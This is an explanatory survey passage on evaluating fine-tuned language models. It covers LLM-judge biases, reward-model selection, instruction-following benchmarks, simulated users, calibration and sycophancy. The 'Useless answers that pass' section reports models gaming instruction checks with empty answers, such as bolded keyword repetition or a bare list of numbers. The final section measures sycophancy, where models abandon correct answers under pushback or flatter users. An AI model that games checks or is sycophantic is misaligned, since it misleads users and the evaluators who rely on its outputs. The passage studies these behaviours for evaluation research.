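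Model judges are usually better at ranking models than at deciding single pairs. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about research papers, the judge's scores for models had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's scores. On individual pairs, the judge scored only about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test of questions about code, panels of models agreed with panels of people in 88.2% of comparisons between whole systems.

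Averaging explains much of this difference. If a judge reverses the correct verdict at random with probability $e$, a true win rate of $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{judge}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(p-0.5)$$

If the judge's error rate $e$ is 20%, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. The better model still comes out ahead, but detecting its lead takes about 540 prompts instead of 190. These figures hold only if the errors favor neither model. A high correlation across models of very different strength is weak evidence that the judge can separate two neighboring checkpoints.

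### Order

Chen and colleagues measured order bias by showing each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and counting how often the judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different answer. On 526 comparisons of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini did this 78.7% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 did it 10.6% of the time. Random choices would give 50%, so position must have decided many of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

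The 78.7% applies to creative texts averaging about 3,500 tokens and is not a general error rate for GPT-4o-mini. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on answers of a few hundred words, the model picked the same position twice in about 29% of comparisons, although their judges could also choose a tie.

Soumik considers position bias negligible in current models. When his five judge models compared two identical answers, none favored the first position by more than 4 percentage points. But a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers, and he notes that a judge can pass this test and still reverse its verdicts on real pairs when the order of the answers is swapped.

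The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doesn't show which answer was better. Suppose a judge's verdict changes with the order on 78.7% of prompts and favors the better checkpoint on 70% of the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, the better checkpoint's win rate is only 54%, because most prompts are ties.

In Soumik's tests on LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. One answer in every LLMBar pair is clearly better, so each new tie counted as an error. A better prompt can prevent some ties. With swapping alone, Claude Sonnet 4 declared ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs, but adding the rubric and reasoning reduced this to 12.5%.

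### Length

Mikhailov and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that people had called a tie but for which the judge picked a winner. On average across their twelve judges, the longer answer won in 68.7% of these pairs (not of all ties), while a judge unaffected by length should pick it about 50% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, often with good reason. Across all comparisons, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and model judges chose it 64.9% of the time, so only the 4.7-point difference is evidence of bias. For overall quality, the difference was about zero when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

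The direction of length bias depends on the judge. Soumik padded answers with text that added no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the original, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 12 points less often. All five judges usually recognized when a longer answer was more complete.

Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

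### Correcting a win rate for length

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the candidate beats the baseline on prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}\mid x) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{d_x}{s}\Big) + c\,g_x\Big)$$

The number $a$ is now the candidate's general advantage. The term $d_x$ is the length of its answer minus that of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $b$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ levels off for large differences, so each additional word matters less. The term $g_x$ describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and $c$ adjusts for how the candidate's performance varies with that difficulty. Fitting finds the $a$, $b$ and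 $c$ that best match the verdicts.

Setting every $d_x$ to zero removes the length term, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. Averaging what remains over the $n$ prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$\hat p_{\text{LC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sigma(a + c\,g_x)$$

Swapping the two models changes the sign of all three terms, so the two win rates still add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself still gets 50%.

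Suppose a new checkpoint's answers are 200 tokens longer than the old one's on half the prompts and equally long on the other half, so $s$ is 100. The judge picks the new checkpoint's answer on 68% of the prompts where it is longer and 48% of those where the lengths match, so the raw win rate is 58%.

If we leave out the prompt term, the equal-length prompts give $\sigma(a) = 0.48$, so $a = -0.08$. The other prompts give $\sigma(a + b\tanh 2) = 0.68$. Since $\tanh 2$ is 0.964, $b$ is about 0.86. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.08)$, or 48%, so the new checkpoint's apparent lead came entirely from prompts where it wrote more.

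Correcting for answer length makes a score harder to inflate. Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and compared both with its ordinary answers. The raw win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. With the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

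Correcting win rates for length can remove real quality along with the bias if the extra text is useful. When one checkpoint writes longer answers on every prompt, there are no equal-length answers to compare, so the corrected result depends on the assumed curve. The correction can also raise the win rate of broken answers. When the researchers cut off most of GPT-4's answers after a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 12.2%, even with a safeguard against this trick. This is a concern for SFT checkpoints that stop too early. Reporting both win rates and the average lengths makes such cases easier to notice. The correction does not remove a preference for lists or headings unless the regression includes them.

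### A preference for the judge's own text

A judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing answers of similar quality. Two outside models scored answers from 20 models, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a model chose its own answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

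LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves and nine favored others, all by significant margins. A weakness of this design is that the quality scores also came from models. If the two scorers undervalue a model's style, that model can appear to favor itself when it only disagrees with their scores.

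Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether judges favor models from their own family, using verdicts from humans and unrelated judges as the baseline. In nine of twelve pairings, the judge favored the related model's answers by 5 to 11 points, so the bias seems common but not universal.

Hiding the source of each answer is a partial remedy. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose sets of story ingredients from a fixed list. Judges who scored these sets without labels showed no general self-preference after the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness. Labeling a set as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it. Removing the labels prevents this effect,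 but a judge may still prefer a familiar style.

Using several judges from different families also helps. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and score one another. With one randomly chosen judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples. Rotating through the five judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of judge calls. Rotation gives each judge equal weight, so the differences between each judge's average leaning toward a model and the panel's average cancel out.

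A panel of judges still has any bias that all its members share. In 8.9% of the comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and people disagreed with it, most often because the judges picked a winner where people saw a tie. A majority vote of those five did no better than the best judge alone. Zhu and colleagues' 20% also measures disagreement with the panel, not with people.

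### When the judge's relatives wrote the training answers

Another language model often writes the example answers used in SFT. If that model or a close relative then acts as the judge, it may favor the SFT model's answers because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers and had the same three models judge the fine-tuned ones.

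The leakage score measures by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that student gets from the two teachers, which both act as judges. If each judge gave its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, the score would be 20%. The highest score was 37.1%, for students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on Qwen 2.5 14B, which is what would result if each judge gave its own student a win rate of about 69%. Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in quality alone can't explain why each favored its own student.

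The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but it only detects differences between the two judges, so both could still be biased toward the same superficial style. Li and colleagues found more leakage in smaller students and in those whose training data contained a larger share of the teacher's answers.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared a Claude judge's scores with a GPT judge's on two small models fine-tuned as dental hygiene coaches on answers that Claude had written. Training on the full dataset instead of 1,000 examples didn't make the Claude judge consistently more favorable to both models on any measure. But all the models had learned from Claude, and 1,000 examples may already be enough to pick up its style, so the Claude judge could still be biased toward models trained on Claude's answers.

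Leakage can also affect comparisons between two checkpoints from the same run. The later one has been trained longer to imitate the teacher, so a judge related to the teacher may prefer its answers even if they are no more helpful. The risk is probably greater when comparing SFT runs whose data came from different teachers. Hiding the models' names doesn't help, because the teacher's influence shows in the text of the answers.

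A judge from a model family that wrote none of the training answers is safer. It may still be indirectly related to the teacher, since developers often train models on other models' outputs and don't always disclose it. If two judges from different families rank the checkpoints differently, people should compare a sample of the answers before anyone treats the win rate as a measure of quality.

### When one reward model both selects and trains

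A team preparing for RLHF may already have a reward model, which can score a checkpoint's answers with little compute. The team might use this score to choose a checkpoint, since the next stage will train the model to raise it, but the score is only an estimate of quality and can have the same faults as a judge's verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models, like judges, favor longer answers.

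Suppose a reward model compares two checkpoints. Checkpoint A has a true quality of 5.0, but the reward model overrates its long answers by 0.6 points, for a score of 5.6. Checkpoint B has a true quality of 5.3 and is scored accurately, so the reward model selects A. Preference learning then rewards even longer answers, which can add to the error that got A selected. If the team evaluates the final model with the same reward model, both the selection and the preference learning look successful.

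Errors in the reward model can account for much of the winning checkpoint's lead. If those errors and the checkpoints' true qualities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the lead is error on average. The reward model may still help predict how high the next training stage can push the reward score, which is different from how much people will like the final model.

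It is safer to select the checkpoint with human comparisons or a judge that was not used in training, and to reserve some human comparisons only for the final evaluation. A second reward model trained on the same preference data helps less, because it has probably learned some of the same errors. DPO has the same problem if one judge both labels the preference pairs and selects the checkpoint.

### What judges save and what people add

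The strongest argument for using a model as the judge is cost. Soumik's best setup cost about $0.001 per comparison. Mikhailov and colleagues paid people about $25 an hour, and each comparison took 12 minutes, so it cost about $5. At these rates, 500 comparisons cost 50 cents with the model and $2,500 with people, who would need 100 hours. The annotators also checked facts and wrote reasons for five separate verdicts. Asking them for a single quick choice would cost less, but still far more than using the model.

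A judge model can apply the same prompt to every checkpoint, while human raters get tired, interpret instructions differently or leave the project. This consistency is useful only if the judge stays the same, so earlier and later results can become hard to compare when the provider retires it.

Human comparisons are still necessary because they show what the model judge gets wrong. They matter most in fields where the judge lacks expertise. On medical reviews, the judges that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with experts only about half the time. Human raters are also imperfect, and one in a hurry may miss an error that a good model judge would catch.

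A small sample of human verdicts can correct a win rate estimated from a large sample of automatic ones. Suppose the judge gives a new checkpoint a 58% win rate on 2,000 prompts. On 200 additional prompts, people give it 53% while the judge gives it 59%. Subtracting this six-point difference from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 52%. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±5 points, compared with ±7 for the 200 human verdicts alone. At 75% agreement, this simple correction is no more precise than the human verdicts alone.

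The sample of pairs that people review should be random, because reviewing only the pairs on which several judges disagree misses the cases where all the judges make the same mistake.

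## What can a test with fixed inputs and a fixed checking rule measure?

A scripted test replaces the judge with a program that checks each answer for a property chosen in advance. This avoids the judge's biases, but the program checks only that property, and scoring the answer can still introduce errors. These tests most often use instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required format or a forbidden word.

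### From one prompt to a score

Suppose the moon-landing prompt now reads "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in exactly three bullet points, in at most 40 words, without the word 'gravity'." A checkpoint answers:

- Three astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket.
- Two of them walked on it and bounced, because gravity is weak there.
- Then they all flew home and splashed into the sea.

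The answer has three bullet points and 33 words, but it contains "gravity", so it meets two of the three instructions. It scores 67% per instruction and zero per prompt, because a prompt only counts as a pass if the answer meets every instruction. For a test with $n$ prompts, the two scores are

$$A_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i}, \qquad A_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}$$

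where $k_i$ is the number of instructions in prompt $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer meets instruction $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the test has one more prompt, with a single instruction that the model meets, the scores become 75% per instruction (three of four) and 50% per prompt (one of two).

The score per instruction is better for finding what to fix. The score per prompt is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends heavily on how many instructions each prompt contains. A model that meets each instruction 80% of the time, independently of the others, passes 80% of prompts with one instruction and 51% of prompts with three.

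Real instructions aren't independent. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three such constraints. Most models' pass rates with three constraints were about a third of their pass rates with one. At that ratio, a model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks would pass about 14% of three-constraint tasks, twice the 7% expected if the constraints were independent. One likely reason is that the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model could solve, which probably removed many of the hardest combinations.

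### IFEval and its two ways of scoring

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which made this kind of test standard. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including word counts, required keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. The researchers attached one to three random instructions to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the prompts by hand.

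Even a simple rule can reject an answer that follows the instruction. If an email has to end with a particular postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a search for the exact text fails because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score also checks versions without bold and italic marks, without the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), without the last line, and with every combination of these changes. The answer passes the loose check if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

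Loose scoring can pass answers that break the rule. For example, an answer that is ten words over a limit may pass once its first line is removed. GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. A much larger difference for an SFT checkpoint would suggest that the checkpoint adds chatty openings or stray formatting, which is easier to fix than an inability to follow the instruction.

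IFEval no longer separates strong models well. LLM Stats, which collects published results, had Qwen3.5-27B in first place in June 2026 with 95.0%.

### Instructions that training didn't cover

The 25 types of instruction in IFEval are public, and developers write training examples from the same list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts attach these instructions to real user requests that had never been public, and it keeps IFEval's strict and loose scoring. The paper also provides 29 other types for training, so that developers don't need to train on the test types.

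Their results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model include its SFT stage:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After DPO and RLVR on checkable instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the IFEval and IFBench scores to overfitting: models have learned to follow a small set of instructions instead of learning the general skill. Overfitting can't explain all 52 points of the SFT model's gap, because the researchers chose difficult instructions for IFBench. Even a model trained on neither set would probably score lower on IFBench.

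Another of their experiments separates familiarity from difficulty. They trained models on IFEval's own instruction types but changed the number ranges, for example asking for 20 to 40 sentences where the test asks for 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's ranges. Both groups took the same test, so the difference came from what they had practiced. A developer whose SFT data contains IFEval-style instructions therefore learns more from IFBench, at least until training data also covers IFBench's instruction types.

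A fixed checking rule removes the judge's errors but not the uncertainty from using a small set of prompts. With 300 prompts, a score of 20.7% has a margin of error of about ±4.6 points. The SFT and DPO scores on IFBench differ by 4.8 points, with a margin of ±6.7 if they are treated as separate experiments, so the improvement could be due to chance. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would narrow the margin.

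When IFBench came out, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The ranking doesn't follow general ability. Ai2, which developed IFBench, reported in May 2026 that three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. All of these are finished models, so their scores aren't a reasonable target for an SFT checkpoint.

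Scripted tests and judged answer quality can also give different rankings of SFT data. Han and Huang found that training on a selected part of a dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset was consistently better on IFEval. They suggest that following precise instructions depends more on how much the training data covers than on how good each example is.

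### Changing one detail at a time

Paired inputs can help a developer learn why a model failed, which a single score can't show. The test's author writes two versions of each prompt that differ in one detail and applies the same rule to both. Any consistent difference in the results comes from that detail. Tests of honesty use the same design, for example by adding a user's mistaken opinion to one version.

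Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to word counts in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They wrote 100 short tasks that each required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the wording of that requirement. The table gives the average for nine models, where $N$ is the number of words.

| Wording | Answers with exactly $N$ words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
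| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

A positive sentence that puts the number at the end loses 18 of the 21 points lost between the top and bottom rows, so most of the drop can occur without negative wording. The "avoid" sentence differs from the original in length, word order and polarity, so comparing only those two sentences can't identify the cause.

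Wording also changed the models' ranking. With "Use no word count except N," about 24% of model pairs switched order compared with the plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth. A test that uses one phrasing for each instruction therefore partly measures how well that phrasing suits each model. Using several phrasings and reporting both the average and the worst result reduces this effect.

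In a paired test, only the pairs with different results affect the estimate. If $b$ of $n$ pairs pass only in the original version and $c$ pass only in the changed version, the difference and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on 200 pairs of prompts, each with an original and a changed version. It passes only the original in 40 pairs, only the changed version in 10, and gets the same result on both in 150. Its pass rate is 15 percentage points lower on the changed prompts, with a margin of error of ±6.6 points. Some pairs would differ even if the prompts were identical, because sampling is random, and running the original prompts twice shows how many.

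### Scripts with several turns

A script can also contain a series of user messages. Every model then gets the same requests in the same order, and the script determines which instructions the checker applies at each turn. *CAPITU* (2026), a Portuguese test, reports accuracy at each turn and the share of conversations in which the model follows all the applicable instructions at every turn. These two measures resemble scores per instruction and per prompt.

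A fixed script can't adapt to the model's answers. Suppose the second message after the moon-landing answer is "What did the third astronaut do?" This makes sense after the answer with three bullet points. If another checkpoint mentioned only Armstrong and Aldrin, the question refers to someone who hasn't come up, and a good reply may not contain what the checker expects. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) calls this problem conversation drift and avoids it by also fixing the assistant's earlier answers, so that the model writes only the last one. In IFBench's multi-turn version, the model similarly receives a request, a ready-made answer, and a message asking it to rewrite that answer to meet a new constraint.

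Fixing the conversation history hides the effects of a model's own mistakes, as it does in a prompted comparison. Xu and colleagues, who also fixed the earlier answers, found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. The models might have had more trouble if they had written the earlier answers themselves.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same 200 cases. In the test, users gradually add or change requirements, and a fixed rule then checks whether the final answer meets them.

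| Method | What the model receives | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | The whole conversation up to the last request | 32.5% |
| Replayed user turns | User messages from an earlier conversation | 35.0% |
| Simulated user | Messages that respond to the model's own answers | 36.5% |
| Fixed templates | The same facts, stated mechanically at each turn | 43.5% |

The three lowest pass rates are too close to tell apart with 200 cases. The rate for fixed templates is probably higher because they state each requirement clearly, which makes the task easier than a real conversation.

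Similar averages can hide large changes in individual results. The researchers chose cases that one model had passed and another had failed in their own conversations. The failing model passed 45.8% of the time when given the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and 62.5% when also given that model's answers. The effect was about as large in the opposite direction. As a control, the researchers gave models their own earlier conversations again, and at most 3.6% of the results changed. A history written by a strong model can therefore make a weak SFT checkpoint look better than it would in its own conversation.

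### Simulated users

Alternatively, a second language model can play the user, with a goal and some facts that it reveals as the conversation goes on. A simulated user can answer a checkpoint's questions, object to a mistake and ask follow-up questions that make sense. However, checkpoints no longer all receive the same inputs, and the test's result depends partly on how the simulator behaves.

Chen and colleagues found that an unrestricted simulator sometimes revealed facts too early or drifted from its assigned situation. In TurnFlow, a language model therefore reads the answer, fixed rules decide what the user should do next, and a language model puts that decision into words. Switching the simulator's model changed pass rates by at most 4%. Other tests are more sensitive to this choice. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success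 rate on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

Simulated users are often too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. People sent short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and seldom expressed annoyance.

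This matters less if two checkpoints are tested with the same simulator and the inflation affects both equally, but it may not. A checkpoint that never asks for missing information loses little when the simulated user volunteers everything, so a simulator could hide a weakness that real users would notice. A small set of conversations with people can show whether the ranking holds.

### Good answers that fail

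Scripted tests of SFT models often produce false failures because these models are new, their formatting is unstable, and the test software may not match their training.

The chat template is a common cause. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five instruction-tuned models. Some surround each turn with special markers, while DeepSeek's 7B model uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". An SFT model given another model's template receives input in a format it was not trained on.

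To choose a starting point for preference learning, a developer should normally test with the template from SFT, even if another template scores higher, because the next stage will use the SFT template too. In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 on eight tasks with its own template and 0.31 with a plain one from another model. The differences were largest on tasks that require structured output. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), leaving out the chat template raised mathematics accuracy on all six models.

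A model may also fail to stop after answering. Models learn to end an answer by producing a special end token, but a model won't learn this from training code that leaves the token out of the loss. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model that kept writing irrelevant text after its answers for this reason, which lowered its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. After the researchers restored the end token to the loss, the score rose above that of the model they had started from.

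Too much training on one format can have a similar effect. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 3,500 financial summaries repeated the same sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, while a version trained on 1,000 did not. Failing to stop is a fault that users would notice, but we can infer little from it about the model's reasoning.

A test's length limit can lower a model's score. In an extreme demonstration, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one checkpoint scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

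Many tests also have to find the final answer in a longer response, usually by searching for a pattern. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), this search failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to one set of science questions, but on almost none of EuroLLM 9B's. The search can also return the wrong text. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that explained its answer or repeated the options on 950 of 1,072 multiple-choice questions. The program took the first option letter it found, which often came from the start of the repeated list.

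Errors in extracting answers from a model's output can reverse a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Qwen 3 32B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when a pattern search extracted the answers, but Qwen scored higher when people read them. The same can happen with two checkpoints. If one answers 70% of questions correctly but the program misses 10% of those correct answers, it scores 63%. That is lower than a checkpoint that answers 66% correctly and loses only 1% of them, which scores about 65%.

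Developers can catch most of these errors by reading a sample of failed answers. They can also report how many responses reached the length limit and how many contained no answer that the program could find. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a manual check of 500 responses found that extraction had worked for 98.7% of them. The researchers left the extraction failures out of the accuracy score, which is reasonable when there are so few. Leaving out many would inflate the score of a checkpoint that often gives no clear answer.

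### Useless answers that pass

A false pass is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to check a passing answer. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a problem about the best price for flowers and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted sections. After RLVR on checkable instructions, the model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The same kind of training lowered Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3 while raising both instruction-following scores.

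Finished models can also pass a check with a poor answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it could answer well, then added the instruction to include exactly five numbers. The new answer was little more than the numbers 0 to 4. It passed, but three model judges gave it a quality score of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the original answer. Among the frontier models they tested, those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests.

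Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. But an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so DeepSeek's poor answer was avoidable. SFT gives models less incentive to take such shortcuts, because it doesn't reward them for passing a check. Selecting checkpoints by IFEval score, or filtering SFT data with the same checker, may still weakly encourage them.

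A fixed rule can fail successful conversations and pass unsuccessful ones on the same test. τ-bench checks each conversation by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The people couldn't check the database, so they may have missed some real failures, and the benchmark has known errors. Even so, the disagreement is too large to treat the rule as a measure of user satisfaction.

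One remedy is to add requirements for passing. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic models, accepts an answer only if it is coherent, is in the right language, and follows the explicit instructions. Another remedy is to have a judge grade the content separately, and then to report how many answers both follow the instructions and respond to the request. This brings back the judge's biases, but only for the part that a program can't check.

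A checker that reads only the answer cannot verify compliance with some instructions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. The final text can look the same whether or not the model did this, so checking would require a record of the model's actions.

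## How are honesty, safety and values tested, and do the results survive preference learning?

A single answer rarely shows whether a model is honest or safe. A refusal can be right or useless depending on the request, and a correct answer doesn't show what the model would do if the user disagreed. Tests of these properties therefore often compare answers to paired inputs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.

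### Honesty and calibration

The simplest honesty tests check whether answers are true, but a model can be wrong without being dishonest. Whether it admits uncertainty is a better sign. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used a prompt with two steps: the model gives only its answer, then states the probability that this answer is correct. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% are correct, and likewise at other levels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

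$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$, and a share $\text{acc}_b$ of correct answers. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, or $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b|$. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and 60% confident in another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10. A model that stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have zero error, so a test should also check that confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

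*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 0$ any guess is worthwhile, and with $c = 3$ the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

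The evidence on which stage harms calibration is mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence and that reinforcement learning and DPO degrade it. Its SFT examples were correct answers to tasks such as classification and trivia, and the SFT loss on such examples is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. SFT on general conversations may not have this effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by how far a model's chosen option on multiple-choice questions was ahead of its runner-up. This lead grew at every stage after the base model in Olmo 2, and through both SFT and DPO in Tülu 3, while accuracy rose much less.

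Calibration can also change within one SFT run. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The score fell by as much as 0.29 between one pass through the data and the next. A calibration result therefore applies only to the checkpoint on which it was measured.

A false answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. When the models judged whether statements with and without negation were true, the probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it until after post-training. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, post-training made their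 answers worse on average, although the probes could still separate the texts. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during SFT.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints from successive training stages of three open models. In SycEval, the model answers a mathematics or medical question, the user argues against the answer with increasing force, and the score is the rate at which correct answers turn into wrong ones. In a test by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask the model to choose between two positions. A model that picks the position matching the user's views 50% of the time is neutral. In ELEPHANT, users ask for personal advice, and a judge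 checks whether the answer flatters the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

Each cell gives the sycophancy score in percent after SFT, after preference learning, and in the final model.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (pushback) | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
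| ELEPHANT (advice) | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference learning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues emphasize that every SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of its score after preference learning, but this ratio makes the later changes look small. On the opinion test, Olmo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end, so the SFT checkpoint had only 68% of the final distance from neutral. Most of that increase came from RLVR rather than DPO.

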